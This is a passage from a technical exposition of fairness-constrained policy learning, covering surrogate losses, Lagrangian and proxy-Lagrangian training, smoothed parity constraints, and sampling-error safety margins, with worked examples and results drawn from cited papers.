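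Suppose g in the last example must also be linear and non-decreasing in x. Such a line can be negative at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive at x = 2. But minimising the hinge loss gives g = 1 at all three values, so the policy treats everyone.

An identity in the proof by Kitagawa and colleagues explains why. When g stays between −1 and 1, its hinge loss is twice the average classification error of the policies "treat if g(x) ≥ t", with the cut-off t drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The analyst will use only the cut-off at zero, but the hinge loss depends on all of them. For example, the line with values −1, −0.01 and 0.98 gives the best monotone policy at zero, but at almost every negative cut-off it also treats the people with x = 1, which lowers the total to −8. Its average total over all cut-offs is about 2, while the average for a constant g = 1 is 8.

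Two conditions on the class of functions are enough to prevent this:

- for every g in the class, every cut-off above −1 and up to 1 produces a permitted treated set
- for every permitted set, the class contains the step function that is 1 inside the set and −1 outside it.

Under the first condition, g's hinge loss is twice an average of the permitted policies' errors, so it can't be lower than twice the error of the best permitted policy. Under the second condition, the step function for that policy achieves this lower bound. The class of linear functions fails the second condition because it doesn't contain these step functions.

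Non-decreasing functions satisfy both. Since the hinge loss is a straight line for g between −1 and 1, training a monotone rule becomes a linear program with one unknown gᵢ per person:

maximise Σ ψᵢ·gᵢ subject to gᵢ ≥ gⱼ whenever xᵢ ≥ xⱼ, and −1 ≤ gᵢ ≤ 1.

When there are several features, xᵢ ≥ xⱼ means that every feature of person i is at least as large as that of person j. In the example, the solution is −1, −1 and 1, which is the best monotone policy. Requiring g itself to be non-decreasing happens to make the logistic loss produce this policy too in this example. g then has the same value at x = 0 and x = 1, log(33/37) ≈ −0.11, because 33 of their 70 scores are positive. But the theorem by Kitagawa and colleagues covers only the hinge loss.

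The guarantee requires an exact minimiser. In one counterexample, half the people have x = 1 and should receive treatment, and the other half have x = 2 and should not, but the rule must be non-decreasing in x. Treating everyone and treating nobody both have an error rate of one half. The function with g(1) = −0.001 and g(2) = 0.001 has a hinge loss of 1.001, almost the minimum of 1, yet it makes the wrong decision for every person. The errors come from thresholding g at zero. If the agency instead treated each person with probability (1 + g)/2, the error rate would be 0.5005.

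Kitagawa and colleagues tried the linear program on the US job training trial that Kitagawa and Tetenov had used. Their rule had to give priority to people with less schooling and lower earnings. They trained it on 6,917 people and evaluated it on 2,306 others. The rule offered training to 78% of the evaluation group and gained an estimated $626 per person after costs, compared with $67 for offering training to everyone. The 95% confidence interval for the rule's result runs from a loss of $618 to a gain of $1,869. The application shows that the method is practical on real data, but they did not compare it with logistic loss.

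### Fairness in the weights instead of the policy class

Kitagawa and colleagues list demographic parity among their restrictions, and the treated sets it permits will rarely include the best unconstrained one. This does not necessarily make logistic loss unsafe under every fairness constraint.

The Lagrangian method can avoid this problem because the constraint changes only the scores, not the class of functions. The fair policy can be an unconstrained optimum for ψ_λ, although it is not one for ψ. For a given λ, minimising the logistic loss exactly gives the best policy if the class contains the loss's unconstrained minimiser for the adjusted scores, which at every x is the log of the ratio of their mean positive part to their mean negative part. Containing some other function with the right signs is not enough, because minimising the loss may still select a function that gets some of the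 signs wrong.

Putting the constraint into the class would be harder. For demographic parity, the first of the two conditions requires equal treatment rates at every cut-off, so g must have the same distribution in both groups. Functions with this property also satisfy the second condition, but they don't form a convex set. If two such functions rank group b's members in opposite orders, their average gives those members similar values, while group a's values may stay spread out. Kitagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions don't provide a general way to obtain a convex problem.

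The Lagrangian method is weak when the policy class is simple, because a penalty can make a correctly specified class misspecified. In the following example, each value of x has 100 people, the groups are the same size and λ is 0.75. The scores have no noise, and g must be linear in x.

| x | Group | Effect | Average adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all b | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | all a | 1 | −0.5 |
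| 2 | half a, half b | 2 | 2 |

Without the penalty, the best policy treats x = 1 and x = 2, and a linear classifier can represent it. With the penalty, the best unconstrained policy treats x = 0 and x = 2 but not x = 1, which no linear classifier can represent. The classifier must therefore differ from that policy on at least one value of x, and the three losses lead to different choices. The totals count one person for each value of x.

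| Loss | Treated | Adjusted total | True total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | x = 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Hinge | everyone | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Logistic | x = 1 and x = 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2/3 |

With logistic loss, the policy is the same as without a penalty. An analyst who sees a gap of 2/3 will raise λ and try again. At λ = 1 the gap is zero, but only because the classifier now treats everyone, for a total of 1.8. It misses the policy that also has zero gap but a total of 2.

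The analyst can look for this problem by training a flexible classifier and a simple one at the same λ and comparing their adjusted totals on new data. A large difference may only mean that simple rules can't perform as well as flexible ones. With few features, the analyst can check this by searching the simple rules exactly. If the search finds a better simple rule than training with the surrogate did, the surrogate is the problem. Monotone rules don't need this check because the multipliers change only the coefficients of the linear program, which finds the exact best response at any λ.

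### Information that logistic regression leaves unused

Even with correct specification, weighted logistic regression can need more data than necessary. Bennett and Kallus trace this to the difference between scores and real labels. At the best parameters, the slope of the loss for each person,

r = |ψ|·(2·σ(g) − (s + 1)),

averages zero among people with any given features x. Logistic regression with two features and an intercept uses only three consequences of this fact: r, r times the first feature and r times the second must each average zero over the sample. But r multiplied by any other function of the features should also average zero, and each such equation contains some information about the parameters.

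Statisticians call these equations moment conditions, and a known formula combines them to give the most precise estimates. It multiplies r by D(x)/Ω(x), where D(x) measures how strongly the average of r responds to the parameters and Ω(x) is the variance of r at x. For ordinary labels of +1 and −1 and a linear g, this ratio is proportional to the features, so logistic regression already uses the best combination. This equivalence fails here because scores vary in size. Suppose one kind of person has scores ten times as large as another's, with the same mix of signs, because the decision they received was rarer. D(x) is then ten times as large and Ω(x) a hundred times as large, so the formula cancels the extra size, whereas weighted logistic regression gives these people ten times the influence.

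Dividing out the weights is safe only when the policy class is correctly specified, because the best decision at each x then does not depend on the decisions at other points. In a restricted class, the weights indicate which mistakes matter most. For the division to be safe in the fairness game, the class would have to be correctly specified for the adjusted scores in every round.

The ideal ratio is unknown, so Bennett and Kallus estimate the policy by training two models against each other. They train a neural network to find the function of the features whose moment condition the current policy violates most, relative to the noise in that condition, and then adjust the policy's parameters to reduce the violation. They call the method ESPRM, for efficient surrogate policy risk minimisation. They also tried a simpler version with a fixed list of functions, such as polynomials up to degree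 three, but it was unstable and occasionally produced extremely poor policies.

In simulations with two features and doubly robust scores, ESPRM typically reduced the average shortfall from the best possible policy by 10% to 20% compared with weighted logistic loss. The simulations used 64 random scenarios at each of seven sample sizes from 100 to 10,000. The two methods performed about equally when a neural-network policy was used in scenarios with quadratic outcomes. According to the paper, none of the policy classes was correctly specified, so the gains are encouraging for practical use but do not directly test the efficiency theorem.

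The second test used a French experiment that assigned unemployed people to counselling by a public or a private agency. The outcome was re-employment within six months, minus each programme's average rate. Bennett and Kallus selectively dropped some training records to create confounding, then repeated the analysis on 64 random splits of the data.

| Policy class | Logistic loss | ESPRM | Difference |
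|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.96 | 4.42 | 5.38 ± 5.06 |
| Neural network | −1.75 | 7.68 | 9.42 ± 5.17 |

The values are in thousandths, so the improvements are small in absolute terms. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because all 64 splits reuse the same experiment and are not independent.

Kallus (2021) later proposed a simpler approach called retargeting. If the class is correctly specified, the best policy stays the same when the analyst multiplies all scores at x by any positive number. The analyst can therefore give less weight to kinds of people who almost always received the same decision and whose scores are the noisiest. This should also work with adjusted scores at a fixed λ, provided that the analyst multiplies the penalty along with the rest of the score and still measures the gap in the original population.

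### Weights in networks that fit every label

A large neural network can avoid misspecification, but the weights may stop affecting what it learns. If it can match every label in the training data, it can reduce every person's logistic loss towards zero by scaling up g, whatever the weights are.

Suppose one example has x = −1, a negative label and a weight of 1, and another has x = 1, a positive label and a weight of 100. Let g = θx + c. For large θ, the weighted logistic loss is smallest when c is about ½·log(100) = 2.3, which puts the boundary g = 0 at x = −2.3/θ. The larger weight pushes the boundary away from the second example, to −0.23 when θ is 10. But θ keeps growing during training, and at θ = 100 the boundary is at −0.023. In the limit, the boundary is halfway between the two examples, where it would be with equal weights.

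In 2019, Byrd and Lipton found that example weights influenced deep networks early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it.

For the Lagrangian method, this means a penalty may have no effect until it flips a label. With scores of 15 and −2.5 and a true effect of 1, a penalty of 1.5 should change the decision from treating everyone to treating nobody. But it changes the scores to 13.5 and −4, so every label stays the same. A network that has matched all the labels will make the same decisions on the training data as before, so the analyst will see no response to λ. Outcome-model scores reduce the problem because they are the same for everyone with the same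 features. In this example they would all change from 1 to −0.5, and every label would flip.

Wang, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) traced the fading effect to the exponential decline of the logistic loss for large g. They proposed losses that decline more slowly, like an inverse power of g. If the loss declines like 1/g in the two-point example, the boundary stays at about x = −0.82 however large θ becomes. The weights then keep their influence, but a network that matches noisy labels still learns the noise. Stopping training early or penalising complexity addresses both problems, so an analyst who uses a large network should do one of these even if the software doesn't require it.

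### What the game needs from the classifier

The guarantee for exponentiated gradient assumes that each round's classifier is the exact best response to the multipliers. Suppose instead that its adjusted value is always within α of the best in its class. The inequality for the policy player then becomes

average of L(π_t, λ_t) ≥ max over Q of L(Q, λ̄_t) − α,

and the most that either player can gain by switching rises from the regret to the regret plus α. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan proved a guarantee of this kind in 2019 for a learner with a fixed error. More rounds reduce the regret but leave α unchanged.

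If each classifier can fall short by α, then ν + α replaces ν in the earlier bounds. With the earlier figures of $5,000 for the largest possible difference in value and $250,000 for the cap B, and with ν at $10, an exact classifier guarantees a value within $20 of the best and a violation of at most 2.01 percentage points. If α is $50, the value guarantee weakens to within $120 of the best, while the bound on the violation rises only to 2.05 points. The bound on the violation is less affected because the algorithm measures the gap directly from the policies' decisions, whichever loss produced them.

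The stopping test does not detect α, so the analyst has to bound it another way. If the model class is correctly specified, the square-root bound implies that α is at most √(E|ψ_λ| × excess logistic loss). The average weight E|ψ_λ| tends to grow with the multipliers, especially when one group is small, so the same excess loss gives a looser bound on α when the constraint is strict. If the class is misspecified, the surrogate loss gives no general bound on α, however long training runs.

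## Smooth approximations of the fairness constraints

In the reduction, the surrogate loss replaces only the weighted error. A bad surrogate can lead to a bad policy, but the analyst still measures the true fairness gap in the training data.

Many methods for neural networks smooth the constraint as well. The treatment rates depend on g through a step at zero, which has no slope, so these methods replace the step with a smooth function φ(g) and run gradient descent on the whole Lagrangian:

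training loss + λ·(average φ(g) in group a − average φ(g) in group b − ε).

Training with a smooth approximation can take a single run, while the reduction trains a new classifier in every round. But the constraint then limits the smoothed gap, which can be zero even when the actual treatment rates are very different.

### A smoothed gap of zero

The simplest choice is φ(g) = g, which compares the average g in the two groups. This is equivalent to limiting the covariance between g and group membership, a popular constraint that Zafar and colleagues introduced in 2017. If each group has four people, with g equal to 1, 1, 1 and −3 in group a and to 3, −1, −1 and −1 in group b, both averages are 0, even though g is positive for three people in group a and only one in group b.

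| Measure | Group a | Group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average g | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average σ(g) | 0.560 | 0.440 | 0.120 |
| Average σ(5g) | 0.745 | 0.255 | 0.490 |
| Treatment rate | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Both groups have the same average g, but the policy treats three people in group a and one in group b. If we subtract 2 from everyone's g, the smoothed gap stays at zero, but the policy then treats nobody in group a and one person in group b. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove that linear constraints of this kind never depend on the intercept of g, although the intercept helps determine who gets treated.

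The sigmoid σ(g) stays between 0 and 1, so nobody can count as more than one treated person. If the smoothed decision φ(g) is within γ of the actual decision for everyone, the smoothed gap and the true gap differ by at most 2γ. A steeper sigmoid makes γ smaller, but it is also flatter away from zero. At g = 1, the slope of σ(5g) is only about a sixth of the slope of σ(g), so the gradient provides little information about how to change decisions for people with that score.

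Noisy scores are a particular problem for the sigmoid in policy learning. An unconstrained classifier trained with logistic loss has σ(g) = m₊/(m₊ + m₋), where m₊ and m₋ are the mean positive and negative parts of the scores. Suppose treatment helps everyone in group a by 1, with m₊ = 30 and m₋ = 29, and harms everyone in group b by 1, with m₊ = 29 and m₋ = 30. The classifier treats all of group a and none of group b, so the gap in treatment rates is 1. The sigmoid averages 30/59 in group a and 29/59 in group b, so the smoothed gap is 0.017.

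### Tests on real data

Lohaus and colleagues compared several methods on six datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. They required a gap of zero and trained both linear classifiers and more flexible ones using a radial kernel, which compares each person with a sample of the training examples. These are some of their test results for the covariance constraint.

| Dataset and classifier | True gap, no constraint | Smoothed gap, with constraint | True gap, with constraint |
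|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dutch census, flexible | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Adult, flexible | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The CelebA task is to predict whether a celebrity is smiling in a photograph, with groups defined by sex. The constraint almost eliminated the smoothed gap but barely changed the true gap. It also excluded good solutions, such as the linear classifier from the paper's method, which had a true gap of 0.02 but a smoothed gap of 0.42.

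A flexible classifier can satisfy the covariance constraint by changing g a lot for a few people, which moves the group averages but hardly affects the treatment rates. However, the comparison put the constraint at some disadvantage, because Lohaus and colleagues chose the other training settings for accuracy alone. When they took fairness into account, the covariance constraint did much better on most datasets, though it still failed on CelebA with a linear classifier.

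Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, trace the discrepancy to the people far from the decision boundary. The true gap minus the smoothed gap equals the difference between the two groups in the average of

1{g > 0} − φ(g),

and when φ is unbounded, a few extreme values can dominate this average. With a linear φ, 7.6% of the people in the Adult data, 5.1% in COMPAS and 0.8% in a bank marketing dataset were outliers of this kind, and nearly all of them had positive predictions.

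In tests on these three datasets with linear classifiers, a sigmoid with adjustable steepness gave smaller true gaps than the linear, hinge and log-sigmoid surrogates. Yao and colleagues also tried multiplying φ in one group by a factor updated during training to make the smoothed gap match the true one. This helped the unbounded surrogates but sometimes made the bounded ones slightly less fair.

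*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) also rejects the covariance constraint because g is unbounded. It recommends bounded surrogates and imposes them as hard constraints instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The drawback is that the constraints are no longer convex.

Convex surrogates are still common in optimisation research. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) uses the COMPAS data to test how fast its algorithms converge, with φ(g) = log₄(1 + exp(g)) as one of its two surrogates. At g = 10 this function is about 7.2, so one person with g = 10 counts as about seven treated people. This overcounting does not matter for a speed test, but fast convergence on this problem is not evidence that the resulting classifier is fair.

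### Using the true gap to set the multiplier

If the policy class is flexible, smoothing the constraint can give the right policy for each multiplier λ and still lead to the wrong multiplier. A linear φ adds λ·w·g to the expected logistic loss at x, where w is the average fairness weight there. The slope of the loss at g = 0 is then −(τ − λ·w), where τ is the treatment effect. Because the loss is convex, the best g is positive exactly when τ exceeds λ·w, which is the same decision the adjusted score gives.

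Suppose the analyst raises λ until the smoothed gap is zero. For the six people in the running example, with g restricted to values between −5 and 5, this happens at λ ≈ 0.645. The policy then treats persons 1, 2 and 4, but the true gap is 1/3. An analyst who looked at the treatment rates would keep raising λ to just above 1, where the policy also treats person 5 and the true gap disappears.

Lohaus and colleagues use this idea in their method, SearchFair. It trains a classifier with a convex smoothed penalty, measures the true gap, and adjusts λ by repeatedly halving an interval. They prove that the true gap changes continuously with λ if the training objective is strongly convex and almost nobody is exactly on the decision boundary. If the classifier favours group a at one λ and group b at another, some λ in between therefore gives a gap of zero, without any randomisation. The theorem does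 not guarantee accuracy, and on the Adult data the linear version of SearchFair did no better than predicting the same label for everyone. The search also works for only one constraint at a time.

### The proxy-Lagrangian

*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) extends the idea to several constraints and to training by gradient descent. Updating the policy's parameters requires the gradient of each constraint, but updating the multipliers requires only its value. The policy player can therefore use a smooth violation ṽ_k while the multiplier player uses the true violation v_k.

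The multipliers are now weights that add up to 1, with λ₀ on the training loss and λ_k on constraint k. The policy player minimises

λ₀·loss + Σ λ_k·ṽ_k,

and the multiplier player maximises

Σ λ_k·v_k.

If the policy violates a constraint, the multiplier player gains by moving weight from the loss to that constraint. If the policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, the multiplier player does best by putting all the weight on the loss. The algorithm keeps a square matrix M with a row and a column for the loss and for each constraint. All entries start equal, and each column sums to 1.

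1. Find the weights λ that M leaves unchanged, i.e. Mλ = λ.
2. Move the policy's parameters one gradient step down the smooth objective.
3. Measure the true violations v_k of the policy from the start of the round, counting the violation for the loss as zero.
4. Multiply the entry in row i and column j of M by exp(η·v_i·λ_j), where η is the step size, and rescale each column to add up to 1.

The algorithm returns a randomised policy that draws the policy from each round with probability proportional to that round's λ₀. Policies from rounds with most of the weight on the constraints are therefore rarely drawn. A small linear program then finds the best mixture of the saved policies, and this mixture needs at most one more policy than there are constraints.

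The two players have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and there is no known efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium in general. The algorithm instead approaches a semi-coarse correlated equilibrium, a term from *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018). In this equilibrium, the policy player could not have done better on average with any fixed policy, and the multiplier player could not have done better with any fixed rule for reassigning its weights, such as always moving the weight on the loss to constraint k.

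That swap enforces the true constraint. It would have gained the multiplier player λ₀·v_k in each round. So if the average gain from any swap is at most δ, the randomised policy exceeds limit k by at most δ divided by the average λ₀.

The guarantee on the policy's quality is weaker than in the exact game. There, the learned mixture is nearly as good as the best policy within the true limits. Here, it is nearly as good as the best policy within the *smooth* limits, and this comparison can be empty. The theorem requires ṽ_k to be at least as large as v_k. With hinge functions, the smooth gap in favour of group a is

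E[max(0, 1 + g) | A = a] + E[max(0, 1 − g) | A = b] − 1.

The smooth gap in favour of group b is defined in the same way, with the groups swapped. Since max(0, 1 + g) + max(0, 1 − g) is never below 2, the two smooth gaps always add up to at least 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. No policy can satisfy a two-sided limit below 1, not even one that treats everybody. With such a limit, the theorem gives no guarantee about the quality of the learned policy. It also no longer guarantees that the average λ₀ stays away from zero, so the analyst has to check after training whether the bound on the violations is meaningful.

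Lohaus and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier method that used hinge-type bounds for both players. On their toy dataset, no classifier satisfied both bounds unless the permitted gap was above 1.13, although the true gap cannot exceed 1.

The convergence proof for gradient descent also requires a convex loss and convex smooth constraints, so it does not cover neural networks. Cotter and colleagues still recommend gradient descent for networks, hoping that some of the saved policies will be good enough for the linear program to combine.

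Their experiment on the Adult data used linear models to predict high incomes. Among people who had high incomes, the rate of positive predictions in each of four groups had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. These are the test results after the linear program reduced the mixtures.

| Method | Error | Women's relative rate | Black people's relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
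| Hinge constraints for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

With hinge constraints for both players, the model overshot the target and made more errors. The proxy-Lagrangian came within a percentage point of the target in both groups with no increase in error. In the experiments by Lohaus and colleagues, it was the only competitor that came close to SearchFair. Its gap on CelebA was 0.05 with a linear classifier and 0.01 with a flexible one. So the method works much better in practice than its guarantee suggests, at least for classification with known labels.

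### Lagrangian dual training of networks

A simpler approach uses the smoothed constraint for both players. In *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020) train a network on its loss plus λ times the violation, and increase λ in proportion to the violation after each pass through the data. For demographic parity, they replace the gap in treatment rates with the gap in the networks' average outputs. They tested small networks with five-fold cross-validation and measured the true gap in treatment rates.

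| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | Bank: accuracy | Bank: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.2% | 0.185 | 82.6% | 0.447 |
| Multiplier fixed at 1 | 83.3% | 0.063 | 77.4% | 0.452 |
| Multiplier updated in training | 83.4% | 0.055 | 81.4% | 0.122 |
| Covariance constraint | 73.3% | 0.104 | 78.6% | 0.036 |

Updating the multiplier helped a great deal on the bank data, where the fixed multiplier reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap. But it still left a gap of 12 percentage points, when the target was zero. The covariance constraint achieved a much smaller gap on the same data but lowered accuracy by about three points. The comparison doesn't include the smoothed gaps, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gap is due to smoothing and how much to incomplete training.

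*Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, 2020) applies the same training to equalized odds and adds noise to protect people's group membership. Its penalty uses the absolute value of the violation, so the multipliers never fall, and a cap keeps them from growing forever. In the exact game, by contrast, a multiplier falls once the violation is below the allowed level.

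Better optimisation does not remove the error introduced by smoothing. In *A Modified Proximal-Perturbed Lagrangian for Non-Convex Non-Smooth Representatives of Fairness Constraints*, Kim, Moon and colleagues modify the Lagrangian so that training converges to a stationary point, where no small change in the parameters gives a first-order improvement. Their fairness guarantee applies to the smoothed constraint, so it limits the true fairness gap only if the surrogate is close to the actual decisions.

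Recent work has made these methods easier to use but has not settled which is best. *Position* (2025) argues that deep learning should replace fixed penalties with constraints, using multipliers that adapt during training, and the bank results above support this. The software library *Cooper* (2025) offers both ordinary Lagrangian training and the proxy-Lagrangian for networks written in PyTorch. According to its documentation, alternating gradient steps for the policy and the multipliers can diverge in general games of this type. Because the field still had no standard method for training networks under constraints, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) built a set of large test problems from US census data and used it to compare three newer algorithms in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*.

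## Sampling error and constraints that fail on new data

Every gap so far was computed on the people in the training records. The agency will apply the policy to other people, and the gap can be larger among them.

Suppose the records cover 9,000 men and 100 women, and a policy offers the course to 40% of each. The standard error of the women's rate is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 4.9 percentage points, while the men's is 0.5 points. The true gap could therefore be 5 or even 10 points even though the measured gap is zero, and nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small sample of women.

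Choosing the policy on the same data makes this worse. If the constraint lowers the achievable value, the learner picks a policy whose measured gap is at the limit, so the true gap exceeds the limit whenever the measured gap is too small. The learner also favours policies whose measured gap happens to be too small. If 20 policies all have a true gap of 10 points, and the limit and standard error are both 5 points, each policy has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 97%.

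### The guarantee for the reduction

Agarwal and colleagues prove how far the output of exponentiated gradient can be from the best fair policy in the population. Let Q̂ be the randomised policy that the algorithm returns, and Q* the most accurate one that truly meets every limit. For demographic parity, with n training examples of which n_a belong to group a, they show that with high probability

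error(Q̂) ≤ error(Q*) + 2ν + Õ(n^(−α)),

violation for group a ≤ (1 + 2ν)/B + Õ(n_a^(−α)) + Õ(n^(−α)).

The terms with ν and B are the optimisation error, which comes from stopping the game early and capping the multipliers. More rounds can make this error arbitrarily small. The Õ terms are the statistical error, where Õ(n^(−α)) means n^(−α) times a factor that depends on the policy class and grows slowly with the confidence required. For most classes α is 1/2, so four times as much data halves the statistical error.

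The statistical error in accuracy depends on the total sample size, while the error in fairness depends on the size of each group. Agarwal and colleagues set ν proportional to n^(−α) and B proportional to n^α to keep the optimisation error from dominating. With α = 1/2, the bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to n², so halving the statistical error can take sixteen times as many rounds.

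The proof also requires the analyst to loosen each limit by about as much as sampling error could distort the measured gap. Otherwise Q* might appear to violate a limit in the sample, and the algorithm could miss it. As a result, the violation can include the sampling error twice, once because the analyst loosened the limit and once because the measured gap was wrong.

The proof gives explicit constants, so we can work through an example. An agency has records on 99,000 people in group a and 1,000 in group b, and chooses among 1,000 simple scorecards or mixtures of them. The first three rows show how far a group's measured treatment rate may be from its true rate. Each margin holds with probability 98.75%, so the four estimates behind the guarantee (the error rate, the overall treatment rate and the two groups' rates) are all within their margins with probability at least 95%.

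| Percentage points | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| One policy fixed in advance, 40% treated | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| All 1,000 policies at once, by direct calculation | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| All 1,000 policies at once, with the proof's constants | 3.6 | 36 |
| Resulting bound on the violation, without optimisation error | 14 | 79 |

In each of the first three rows, group b's margin is about ten times group a's, because group a has 99 times as many people. A violation bound of 79 points is useless in practice, but much of it comes from constants that have to work for any policy class. Using the direct calculation would lower it to 17 points. Collecting another 100,000 records from group a would hardly help, because group b's margin would not change.

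Equalized odds divides the sample further. If 5% of the people in group b defaulted on a loan, the approval rate among defaulters in that group is estimated from only 50 people, and the margin for a single fixed policy rises from 3.9 to 17 points.

### When the scores are estimates too

Agarwal and colleagues assume that every training example has a known label. In policy learning, the value depends on estimated scores, and so does the constraint under take-up parity.

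The first consequence is more noise. Suppose 40% of the 1,000 people in group b would enrol in a course after receiving a letter. If the agency sent letters to everyone in the group, the standard error of that estimated rate would be 1.5 points. If it sent letters to a random half, only 500 people would provide direct evidence, and the standard error would be 2.2 points. With a random tenth, it would be 4.9 points, the same as for a group of 100 in which everyone received a letter.

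The second consequence is bias from errors in the nuisance functions, i.e. the models of outcomes, take-up and propensities. A doubly robust score removes most of this bias, and what remains is proportional to the prediction error times the propensity error.

The bias is a second-order error, so halving both errors reduces it to about a quarter. The nuisance models can therefore converge quite slowly without spoiling the result. With 10,000 records, errors of about n^(−1/4), or 0.1 each, have a product of about 0.01, which is no larger than the ordinary sampling error of n^(−1/2). In Zhou's bounds on the lost value and the violation, the nuisance models contribute only their mean squared error.

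However, an average over everyone can hide a large error in a small group. If the take-up model is off by 10 points for the 1% of people in group b and right for everyone else, its mean squared error is 0.0001, the same as if it were off by one point for everybody. The constraint compares group averages, so the full 10-point error enters the comparison. Analysts should therefore check the nuisance models within each group.

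A flexible model trained on a person's outcome can reproduce it almost exactly. The prediction error for that person is then close to zero, so the correction disappears and the score becomes an ordinary outcome-model score. Sample splitting prevents this by training the models on other people. Each model then has less data to learn from, unless the analyst rotates the folds, as Athey and Wager do.

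### Zhou's two-stage procedure

An agency that has to comply with a limit needs to learn its policy under a tighter limit, not a looser one. Zhou tightens each limit by a safety margin so that the policy still meets the original limit on new data. The margin is hard to choose. One that covers the noisiest policy in the class is safe, but it gives up value needlessly if the agency's final policy is much less noisy.

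Zhou's procedure uses half of the data to find out roughly where the solution is and how noisy the constraints are there:

1. Split the records at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit the nuisance models and run the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues. Call the result Q₁.
3. List the constraints that nearly bind, meaning that Q₁ is within a small tolerance of the limit.
4. Estimate the standard deviation σ_k of each constraint's score at Q₁, and lower its limit d_k to d_k − z·σ_k/√n₁, where n₁ is the size of the first half and z sets the confidence level.
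5. On the second half, refit the nuisance models and run the reduction again with the lower limits. The new policy must also stay close to Q₁: its estimated value may not be lower by more than the tolerance, and its measure for each nearly binding constraint may not be higher by more than the tolerance.

(Zhou writes the power of n₁ in step 4 as a general α, which is 1/2 in the usual case.)

The extra conditions in step 5 are linear in π, so they fit into the adjusted score. If μ₀ is the multiplier on the value condition and μ_k the multiplier on staying close to Q₁ for constraint k, the adjusted score becomes

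(1 + μ₀)·ψ − Σ (λ_k + μ_k)·w_k.

The second stage therefore needs no new software, only more multipliers.

Staying near Q₁ helps because good policies tend to agree about most people. If two policies differ on only 4% of the population, the person-by-person difference in their decisions has a standard deviation of at most 0.2, compared with up to 1 for policies that disagree about everyone. The data can therefore compare them much more precisely. In Zhou's theorem, the lost value is at most of the order of

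complexity term + σ̄·√(log(3/δ)/n₂) + χ²,

where σ̄ is the largest standard deviation of the difference in estimated value between two near-optimal policies, n₂ is the size of the second half, δ is the permitted probability of failure and χ² bounds the nuisance models' mean squared error. The complexity term also depends on σ̄ instead of the worst case over the whole class. The violation of each constraint has a bound of the same form. The theorem leaves out the constants, so it cannot tell an agency how large a violation to expect.

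Zhou's procedure uses each half of the data both to fit the nuisance models and to compute the scores for that half's optimisation. This is reasonable if the nuisance models are simple and correctly specified, as the paper assumes. An analyst using random forests or neural networks would also want separate folds for fitting and scoring within each half.

### The simulation

Zhou tests the procedure on simulated data with a target gap in take-up of 0.3. The naive method solves the constrained problem on the full sample with no safety margin. The one-stage method also uses the full sample but lowers the limit by 1.64·σ_max/√n, where σ_max is the standard deviation for the noisiest policy. The two-stage method follows the steps above. A variant, two-stage-75, draws two overlapping subsamples, each with 75% of the data. This reduces noise but adds some bias. All four methods find the multipliers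 by grid search.

The naive policy loses the least value but often exceeds the target on new data. Both kinds of safety margin make this less common. The two-stage method does best with 750 to 2,000 records, where its policies match or exceed the value of the one-stage policies and control the gap more tightly. With fewer records, half the sample is too little to learn the nuisance functions well. With more, the advantage shrinks because the one-stage margin is already small and splitting the data slows learning.

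If both methods use the same z, the two-stage margin is smaller only when σ_k/√(n/2) is below σ_max/√n, i.e. when the constraint at Q₁ is less than about 71% as noisy as in the worst case. This never happens for demographic parity with treatment rates between 20% and 80%, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no decision is at least 0.4 in that range and at most 0.5 at any rate. The noise in take-up estimates varies more, so the two-stage method can reduce the margin more for them.

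Two details of the evaluation favour the cautious methods. Zhou's count of how often a policy meets the target allows an extra margin for sampling error, so a policy with a gap slightly above 0.3 can pass. One measure of lost value also compares each method with the best policy under that method's own tightened limit, so it does not penalise a method for being too strict. The evaluation covers a single simulated setting, so the range of 750 to 2,000 is not a general rule.

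### Networks that look fair in training

Safety margins work only if the gap in the training data is a noisy but useful measure of the true gap. With a large neural network, it may not be. A network that classifies every training example correctly gives everyone with the same true label the same prediction. It therefore satisfies equalized odds on the training data, and the multipliers have no violation to correct.

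Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, trained networks on the CelebA photographs and found that the violation of equalized odds changed over ten times as much between training and test data as the error rate did. They attribute this to small subgroups. Their bound on the test violation adds up terms of the form

1/(γ·√n_(z,a)),

where n_(z,a) is the number of training examples in group a with label z, and γ is the margin, meaning the smallest amount by which the network's output for the correct class exceeds its output for the other class. The analyst can't make a small subgroup larger, but can demand a wider margin for it.

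Their formula sets the margin for label z in proportion to ñ_z^(−1/4), where the adjusted sample size ñ_z satisfies

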